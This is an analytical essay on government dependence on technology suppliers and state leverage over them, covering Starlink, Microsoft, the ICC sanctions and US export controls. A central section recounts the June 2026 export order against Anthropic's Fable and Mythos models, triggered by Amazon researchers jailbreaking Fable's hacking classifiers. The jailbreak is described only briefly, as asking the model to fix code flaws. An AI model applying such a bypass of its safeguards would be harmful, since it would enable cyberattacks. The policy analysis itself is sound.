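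Ownership also doesn't establish that Palantir could stop the system. If the software runs on a closed military network and its licence keys don't expire, Palantir could refuse to update or repair it but couldn't switch it off remotely. The military would have some time to react, although a targeting system that nobody can repair would soon become unreliable. To check this, an assessor would need the licence, the network design and a test in which military staff run the system without Palantir's engineers.

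### Shaping what officials know

Influence over what officials know is the hardest of the five powers to detect, because the officials may never learn what they missed. The British government sorts public responses to policy consultations with a tool called Consult. Civil servants built it, but it runs on an OpenAI model, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. If the model tended to miss a particular objection or merge it with others, ministers could misunderstand what people had told them, even if OpenAI didn't intend it. Officials can test for this by reading a random sample of responses themselves.

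Companies can also withhold information that governments need. Späth and Molinero Junior cite filings in a lawsuit by American school districts, which indicate that Meta ended internal research after finding that Facebook harmed users' mental health. If the filings are right, Meta had evidence that regulators could not easily have produced, since only Meta can run such experiments on its platform.

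Späth and Molinero Junior also worry about research funding. A 2021 study of four North American universities found that most of the tenure-track academics who disclosed their funding had received money from large technology companies. That shows how widespread this funding is, but a biased result would be much stronger evidence of influence than a grant.

### Political influence and Zingales's loop

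A supplier can also gain power through lobbying, campaign spending and the movement of staff between it and government. An assessor should record these separately, so that the effects of ordinary lobbying aren't mistaken for effects of the government's dependence on the supplier.

Meta reported about $24m of federal lobbying in 2024, or roughly 0.015% of its revenue. Campaign spending can be much larger. Musk spent more than $250m on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with over $100m in pledges. These figures predate the 2026 midterm elections and can be updated from Federal Election Commission filings and companies' quarterly lobbying reports.

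Staff movement is harder to measure. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes a national commission on AI, set up in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and it recommended heavy public investment in AI research by companies and universities. Common Wealth also describes a later task force on research computing as made up of current and former Google employees, but academics and federal officials also served on it. Governments need advisers who understand the technology, and many of them have worked for a large technology company. A more useful test is to list the officials who wrote a specification or chose a supplier, check where they worked in the two years before and after, and look for requirements that only one of those employers could meet.

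Luigi Zingales explained in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) how market power and political power can reinforce each other. A dominant company has large profits to spend on influence and a strong reason to spend them, since new rules might let competitors in. If it wins favourable rules, its dominance grows, which gives it more money and more reason to seek further influence. Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. He thought the strength of this cycle depended on a country's campaign finance laws, its media and the independence of its courts and prosecutors.

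Unlike the privatisation–dependency loop, Zingales's loop doesn't require the government to depend on the company. It is also easier to test, because an assessor can check separately whether dominance increased a company's political influence and whether that influence produced a rule that kept rivals out.

Evidence for the second half is often thin. Common Wealth sees the companies' influence in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order mainly addressed harmful uses and did not make developers disclose their training data, much as Microsoft's chief executive had recommended. But a government may agree with a company for its own reasons, and the order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Lobbying does not always prevent regulatory scrutiny either. Amazon and Microsoft spend heavily on it, yet in November 2025 the European Commission opened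 investigations into whether its gatekeeper rules should apply to their cloud services.

### Does a supplier that uses its leverage lose the customer?

A common objection is that these powers are largely theoretical, since a supplier that used one against a government would lose that government's business and frighten its other customers. Microsoft's experience partly supports this, because Unit 8200 had an alternative supplier and was apparently moving its archive before Microsoft acted. The Wire reports that Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions.

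Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink, which had over 7,900 satellites in orbit by mid-2025, while its nearest rival, OneWeb, had about 650. After the 2022 outage, Ukraine's government courted Musk, and by April 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals.

The punishment a customer can threaten depends on its exit time. Suppose the supplier in the earlier benefits example makes a profit of £2m a year on a system with four years left to run. If the agency could leave in three months, an abuse of the supplier's position would cost it up to 3.75 years of profit:

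£2m × 3.75 = £7.5m

If leaving took three years, the supplier would lose only the final year's £2m. Lock-in therefore gives a supplier more leverage and reduces the money it would lose by using it.

A supplier that relies on repeat business has more to lose by using its position against a customer, because other customers are watching. Taiwan is developing its own satellite network, partly out of concern about Musk's business interests in China, and Poland pays for several systems so that one can replace another. But such reactions take years and depend on customers knowing what happened. In 2022 Ukrainian troops could not tell whether they were facing a technical fault, sabotage or a decision by SpaceX.

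Fear of losing business also does little to deter a supplier that cares more about something else. If Musk believed he was preventing nuclear war, lost subscriptions would hardly have mattered to him. Microsoft faced staff protests and investor pressure, which may well have worried it more than losing one unit's business. If the White House ordered the 2026 restrictions, SpaceX had to weigh Ukraine's anger against US government contracts worth about $22bn.

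### When a refusal protects the public

Some refusals protect people who have no other defence, such as Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who could not vote out the government that was recording their calls. Berger argues that technology companies are one of the few remaining checks, because courts tend to defer to the executive on national security and the security services cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups have urged Microsoft to suspend more of its work for the Israeli government. EFF, an American digital rights group, wants Google and Amazon to publish an independent assessment of Project Nimbus.

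This is a good argument for letting companies refuse such work and for opposing contracts that forbid them to, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to them. The same kind of control let Microsoft stop storing intercepted calls and let Musk cut off service to an army that was retaking its own country's territory. Microsoft acted only after journalists found what its own review in May had missed, and its decision may simply have moved the surveillance to a competitor. Neither the Palestinians whose calls were on Microsoft's servers nor the Ukrainian soldiers near Kherson had anyone to appeal to.

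Governments have reasons to want the final say over how they use a supplier's technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to putting the military's rules "in the hands of one private company" during the department's dispute with Anthropic over conditions on military use. But a government that can overrule every supplier removes a check on itself, and that check matters most when its courts and legislature are weak.

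Berger suggests that companies publish clear policies in advance, and that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions. Published policies would help customers plan and outsiders spot selective enforcement. A federal veto would be riskier, because it could give the US government control over services that other countries depend on. Withdrawing a service already in use needs more justification than declining a contract, because withdrawal can endanger people who had no part in the dispute, whereas a government whose contract is declined can look elsewhere. Before withdrawing a service, the supplier should give notice and a chance to appeal to someone independent of both sides, unless the delay would itself cause serious harm.

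## Checking what a government can make its suppliers do

A government that cannot replace a supplier may still be able to block its exports, delay its data centres or cancel its contracts, sometimes within a day. An assessor should list these powers as carefully as the supplier's own, and find out how fast officials can use each one and who else must agree. The table covers the United States, where most of the large suppliers are based.

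| Instrument | Legal basis | Speed | Who outside the executive must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Contract and procurement law | Weeks or months to negotiate, days to cancel | Nobody for a single contract, though Congress votes the money and courts hear disputes |
| Export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Hours, if officials write to one company | Nobody in advance |
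| Permits for land and power | Local planning law, state utility law, federal environmental law | Months or years | Often a local council or a state utility commission |
| Subsidies | A spending or tax law, such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Months or years to award; officials can hold back unpaid money sooner | Congress, which provides the money |
| Ownership stakes | An agreement with the company and a law that allows the spending | Weeks | The company, and Congress if existing funds don't cover the price |
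| Compelled production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Days | Nobody in advance, though Congress must renew the act periodically |
| Informal pressure | None | Minutes | Nobody, though the Constitution forbids threats meant to suppress speech |

Permits give a president less power than the other instruments, because local and state bodies make most decisions about where a data centre goes and how it gets electricity. Purchasing terms matter most when the customer is large. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow use of their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused and was designated a supply-chain risk as a result, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

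The Defense Production Act lets officials make a company fill the government's orders before anyone else's, as they did with General Motors and ventilators in 2020. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also relied on the act for its reporting requirement. It is much less clear that officials could use the act to make a company retrain a model or remove its safeguards, since the company would then be making a different product.

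Export controls are unusually hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted them from most of the statute under which people normally sue federal agencies, so a company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Officials can also attach conditions to an export licence. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must check every shipment of certain advanced chips, and applicants must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

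### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5 went on general release with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

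On the evening of 11 June Amazon gave officials a report saying its researchers had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got round its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. Officials spent hours the next morning trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government rang at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not describe the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

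Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He cited the risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

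The order barred foreigners from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and it took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. An assessor should compare the wording of an order with what the supplier can technically do, because a supplier that cannot identify which users a partial ban covers has to apply it to all of them.

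Lutnick could act so quickly because he used an "is informed" letter. An agency normally publishes a draft of a new rule and invites comments. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but a letter that covered every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

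The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications. BIS therefore needs approval from fewer departments to impose a licence requirement than to grant a licence.

### Amazon's part and the two accounts

The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon's spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

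Amazon's motive is unknown. It stood to lose money on its shares in Anthropic and on sales of Claude, so it was probably not simply trying to damage a competitor. A cloud provider with many government customers also has good reason to report a security flaw. Even so, Amazon could affect Anthropic as an investor, as a supplier and through its access to officials. An assessor who looked only at the contract between the two companies would miss the last of these.

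*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, the export order was a last resort.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown the report by Anthropic, also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 security executives and experts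 asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic has better evidence than the government on what this jailbreak could do. It named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, while the government has published no evidence. If a Chinese model could produce the same attack, withholding Fable from foreigners did little to keep that attack from Chinese intelligence.

The government's case is stronger when judged by what officials could have known that Friday. They had a report that safeguards had failed on a model whose developer had warned about its hacking abilities. If the flaw had turned out to be wider, a foreign intelligence service might have used it before anyone could respond. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis otherwise sceptical of the order, accepts that public information gave the concern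 about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. A pause of a few days to check the report would have been easy to defend, but withholding the details from the company that had to fix the problem is harder to justify.

### How the dispute ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026)). Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

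Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers expanded early access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research, some of which extended work already under way. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes the original alarm harder to explain.

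The episode passes Dahl's test for power much more clearly than the quarrel between Musk and Trump does. Anthropic refused on Friday morning to withdraw its model and then withdrew it that night, so it almost certainly would not have done so without the order. Informal pressure failed until officials backed it with a legal penalty.

The company also had commercial reasons to settle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965bn. Investors would have worried about a product that the government could switch off. But the order had drawbacks for the government too. Its own agencies were among the users waiting for Mythos, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

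### Whether remote access is an export

No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

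The main doubt is whether a person who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. American export law covers "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit this definition fairly well because anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy, but Fable's users never receive them.

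BIS's past decisions count against the order. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought the bureau lacked it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

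The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a release because someone could train a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to recovering a program's original source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export either.

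Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This could justify an order to keep particular answers from foreigners. The argument does not fit the June letter well, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. He also used a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries to restrict people from outside those countries.

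Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House have also questioned the procedure. Lutnick invoked a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and they asked him whether he had followed the public notice process that the statute requires for its use (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

In November BIS took a different approach to remote access. It now requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Because the licence applies to the chips, BIS does not have to show that remote use is an export. The rule also removed the category for model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The rule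 did not settle whether BIS could send another letter like the one in June.

An assessor should also check who wrote a rule, because the office that signs a decision may have had little to do with making it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule.

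### The testing framework and the licensing argument

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a "voluntary framework" for testing new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the steps. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to assess a model's hacking abilities and decide whether the framework covers it. The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials select together. Trump did not define "trusted partners" or set a date by which the public must get access. He invoked no statute, and the order expressly states that it should not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

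OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, gave GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that officials had requested this and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

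Altman's statement is good evidence of what OpenAI would otherwise have done, but it does not establish why the company agreed. OpenAI may have feared an order like Anthropic's, or it may have thought that good relations with an important customer were worth the 12 days.

Analysts with different politics call the result licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

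The effect can fairly be called licensing, because a developer now has good reason to get permission before a major release. In some ways the arrangement is harsher than an ordinary licence, which usually comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the possibility that the 30 days end while officials and the developer still disagree. Formally, the developer could then go ahead with the release, but it would risk legal and financial retaliation.

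The White House has kept the framework's contents secret from the start. In August it announced that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent.

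Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. This would protect the tests without letting officials decide case by case whom the rules cover.

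The testers' independence also matters. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff can influence the findings, companies have less reason to trust adverse results, and the public has less reason to trust favourable ones.

Just Security also suggests that the largest developers may welcome this system because they have access to the White House and smaller rivals do not. The government and a few companies could then control the market together. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic has asked for laws that apply equally to all frontier developers, and an OpenAI executive has called for compulsory evaluations. Such rules could still favour companies that can afford to comply, so an assessor should watch how long smaller developers wait for approval.

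### When the government owns shares

A shareholding can give a government a share of a company's profits, a say in its decisions, or both. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9bn, using money already set aside for grants to the company. The stake gives the government little control, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier, as a condition of letting Nippon Steel of Japan buy US Steel, the government had obtained a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad but carries no financial interest comparable to the Intel stake.

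OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake in 2026. Unlike the Intel purchase, this is only a proposal, so it gives the government no income or votes. Owning 5% in ordinary shares would not let officials run the company, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its board. Officials would have far more power if the stake came with a veto over model releases.

There is a reasonable case for such stakes. If public money, land and research help to make AI companies rich, taxpayers could receive part of the gain. The difficulty is that the government also regulates these companies. Suppose it owned 5% of a developer worth $1tn, a holding of $50bn, and a delay for safety tests would cut the developer's value by 4%. The delay would cost the government:

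$50bn × 4% = $2bn

Officials would then have a financial reason to approve the model early and to be stricter with its competitors. The Commerce Department already has a similar conflict, because it holds the Intel shares and runs export controls. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. This gave the government a financial interest in approving sales it had restricted on security grounds.

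Putting the shares in a separate fund without voting rights would reduce the conflict, but the Treasury would still benefit when the company did well. An assessor should find out who receives the dividends, who casts the votes and whether either takes part in decisions about licences or contracts.

### Firmer state control in China

The Chinese government can steer its technology companies' everyday decisions as well as block their products. Company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and the large technology companies have party committees. These committees vary in how much they do, so an assessor learns little from their existence alone. An assessor learns more from whether company executives sit on the committees and whether the committees have a say in senior appointments.

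China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. The duty applies "in accordance with law", but a company that thought a request was unlawful could not challenge it in an independent court. An American company can challenge a demand for data before a judge, although it may have to do so in secret.

State bodies also hold small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That stake probably gives the state more influence over the subsidiary than the US government's 10% stake gives it over Intel. It does not include TikTok, ByteDance's app for users abroad.

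Openly disagreeing with the government is also riskier in China. In late 2020, Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later, Chinese authorities halted the $37bn share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he had founded, and he largely disappeared from public view. In the United States, Anthropic published its objections on the night of the export order, and members of both parties questioned Lutnick within a week. But Lutnick still decided when Fable could return, and neither Congress nor a court made him allow it.

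Even in China, the state's dependence on technology companies limits what it can do. The campaign that began with Ant Group cut the value of technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars and discouraged private investment. By February 2025, the government wanted those companies' help with economic growth and competition against the United States. That month, President Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and other executives to a televised meeting, where he promised to support private business.

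## Tracing control across national borders

The US government's powers over its technology companies also affect the foreign governments that use those companies' services. A ministry in Warsaw or Delhi could have a sound contract and a cooperative supplier and still lose a service because of a decision in Washington. An assessor therefore has to find out which governments can compel each supplier to act, and what they could make it do.

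### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of this leverage. Many international networks grow unevenly because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that most others already use. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and a state with authority over them can use them against others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

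Farrell and Newman describe a chokepoint effect, in which the state denies an adversary access to the network, and a panopticon effect, in which the state collects information from what passes through the hub. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is an example of both. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies used SWIFT data to find organisations that funded terrorists, and in 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

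According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs effective jurisdiction over network hubs, and suitable institutions and norms at home, to use the hubs to collect information or deny access. To collect information, it needs a law that requires the hub to hand over data and an agency that can interpret the data. To deny access, it needs an agency that can order an exclusion, a penalty that deters the hub from defying the order, and a target that cannot quickly find a substitute.

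Farrell and Newman also studied the internet, which met only one set of conditions in 2019. American agencies gathered extensive intelligence through American internet companies, but the US government had few legal means of shutting other countries out and a long-standing policy of keeping the network open. The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline suggests that the United States now has the means to deny access to AI, although the order's legality is uncertain.

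### Legal demands for data held abroad

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland. Congress made the case moot in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. An assessor should therefore ask where the servers are and whether an American parent company could retrieve the data.

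The CLOUD Act has safeguards. Prosecutors generally still need a warrant to get the content of messages, and to obtain one they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with foreign law. The act sets out a procedure for this only when the foreign country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. For other countries, the provider depends on the court's general willingness to consider foreign law. The customer may never hear of the demand, because a judge can order the provider to keep it secret.

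Intelligence agencies use a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets, and the agencies need not suspect a crime. Congress renews the section for limited periods, and the 2024 renewal ran until April 2026, so an assessor should check the current text.

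An order that President Biden signed in 2022 limits such surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and it created a body to review complaints from Europeans and some others. That body is part of the executive branch, and any president can change the order. The order also allows surveillance for the purpose of understanding a foreign government's intentions, so it gives some protection to a citizen whose tax file is on an American cloud but very little to a finance ministry's plans for a trade negotiation.

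Congress can also demand documents. In March 2026 the House of Representatives reminded ten technology companies that its subpoenas covered their communications with European regulators, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Two months later, NL Times' *Microsoft accused of leaking Dutch civil servants' names to U.S. government* (2026) reported that Microsoft had given the House emails and minutes naming Dutch officials who enforce the EU's rules for online platforms. These documents came from Microsoft's own correspondence with the regulators, not a customer's mailbox, according to *Netherlands* (2026), a news item on the case. Local storage or encryption would not have prevented the disclosure, because Microsoft was a party to the correspondence.

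### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other serious offences. In 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and in February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and he had to move to a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

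Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court itself had decided to disconnect Khan, since it can switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). When an MP said that Microsoft had to follow the sanction, Milward answered "We did", then repeated that the decision was the court's.

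These versions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can keep serving a court while one official loses his account. They still differ on who closed the account. If Microsoft had warned the court that it would have to act unless the court did, the court's decision would have been little more than a formality. Only the messages between Microsoft and the court could settle whether it gave such a warning.

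Who closed Khan's account matters to anyone deciding how far to trust Microsoft, but it hardly affects the assessment of American power. Khan would almost certainly have kept the account without the sanctions, so the case passes Dahl's test either way. British ministers seem to have missed this. When asked in 2025 what the case meant for the government's own use of Microsoft products, they cited the company's strong denial and declined to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). But Microsoft had not denied that Khan was disconnected.

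To prepare for wider sanctions, the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026 (Nieuws.nl, *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026), although Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had ended the relationship. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole court. American companies had six months to wind down their business with it (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, 2026).

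The US Treasury issued four licences with the sanctions on the International Criminal Court, one of which exempts information technology services (Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)). That licence has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state media report based on a Dutch newspaper. But the Treasury can revoke such a licence at any time, so the court's American suppliers now work for it only with Washington's permission. The State Department openly used another licence, which allows the court's general operations for 180 days, as leverage. It said this period would give member countries time to make "meaningful progress" on American objections.

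### Nayara Energy

The European Union can also exert power through an American company. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it (WorldECR (2025)). Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Staff lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff as a temporary replacement (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara complained that it could not access its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)).

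Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice and before the hearing. Rediff (2025), the stopgap provider's news site, quoted Microsoft as saying it was committed to its customers in India and was in discussions with the EU.

Nobody has established whether EU law required the suspension. *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (WorldECR, 2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara called it Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done there, so the answer could depend on which Microsoft subsidiary supplied the service. The quick reversal suggests that Microsoft had some choice, although it may have found a way to serve Nayara from outside the EU. The Delhi court closed the case once service returned and left Nayara free to return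 to court if the problem recurred.

Nayara cut production at its refinery because it had too little fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Counting that cut as an effect of Microsoft's suspension of services would therefore overstate the damage. A longer suspension might have been more serious.

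The lawsuit probably helped, because Microsoft has a large business in India to protect. A local court would be less useful against American sanctions, since Microsoft could face criminal penalties in the United States for obeying the court.

### American chips in other countries' data centres

US export law can also apply where neither the supplier nor the customer is American. Chinese AI developers that could not import Nvidia's best chips have rented them in other countries. Licence rules already covered chips intended for a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters in May. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November, extends this to rented chips. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

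The rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Large developers train models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is low. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work across sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share workloads.

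Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, and chips whose owner changes their use after import. A Malaysian operator that bought its servers from a Taiwanese company could therefore need an American licence before renting more capacity to a Chinese customer. Washington may find it hard to prosecute that operator, but can deny it more chips. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

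The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The exception favours American cloud companies over local competitors, whether or not the drafters intended it.

The next few model releases from Chinese developers will be weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the 90 days run until 17 February 2027 and a developer can finish a model on capacity it has already rented.

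### Testing the usual defences

Suppliers and governments offer several defences against foreign control, but some protect only against demands for data and others only against a cut-off.

| Defence | Against a legal demand for data | Against a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the customer's country | Weak if a foreign parent can retrieve the data | Weak |
| Encryption keys that only the customer holds | Strong for stored data, usually weak for data in use | None |
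| A supplier's promise to fight orders in court | Moderate, as a judge may narrow the demand | Weak, as the service may stop before a ruling |
| A system that can run without the supplier's network | Strong while disconnected | Strong until it needs updates or repairs |
| A locally owned operator | Strong if it has no foreign parent or business | Strong at first, weaker when it needs foreign chips or software |

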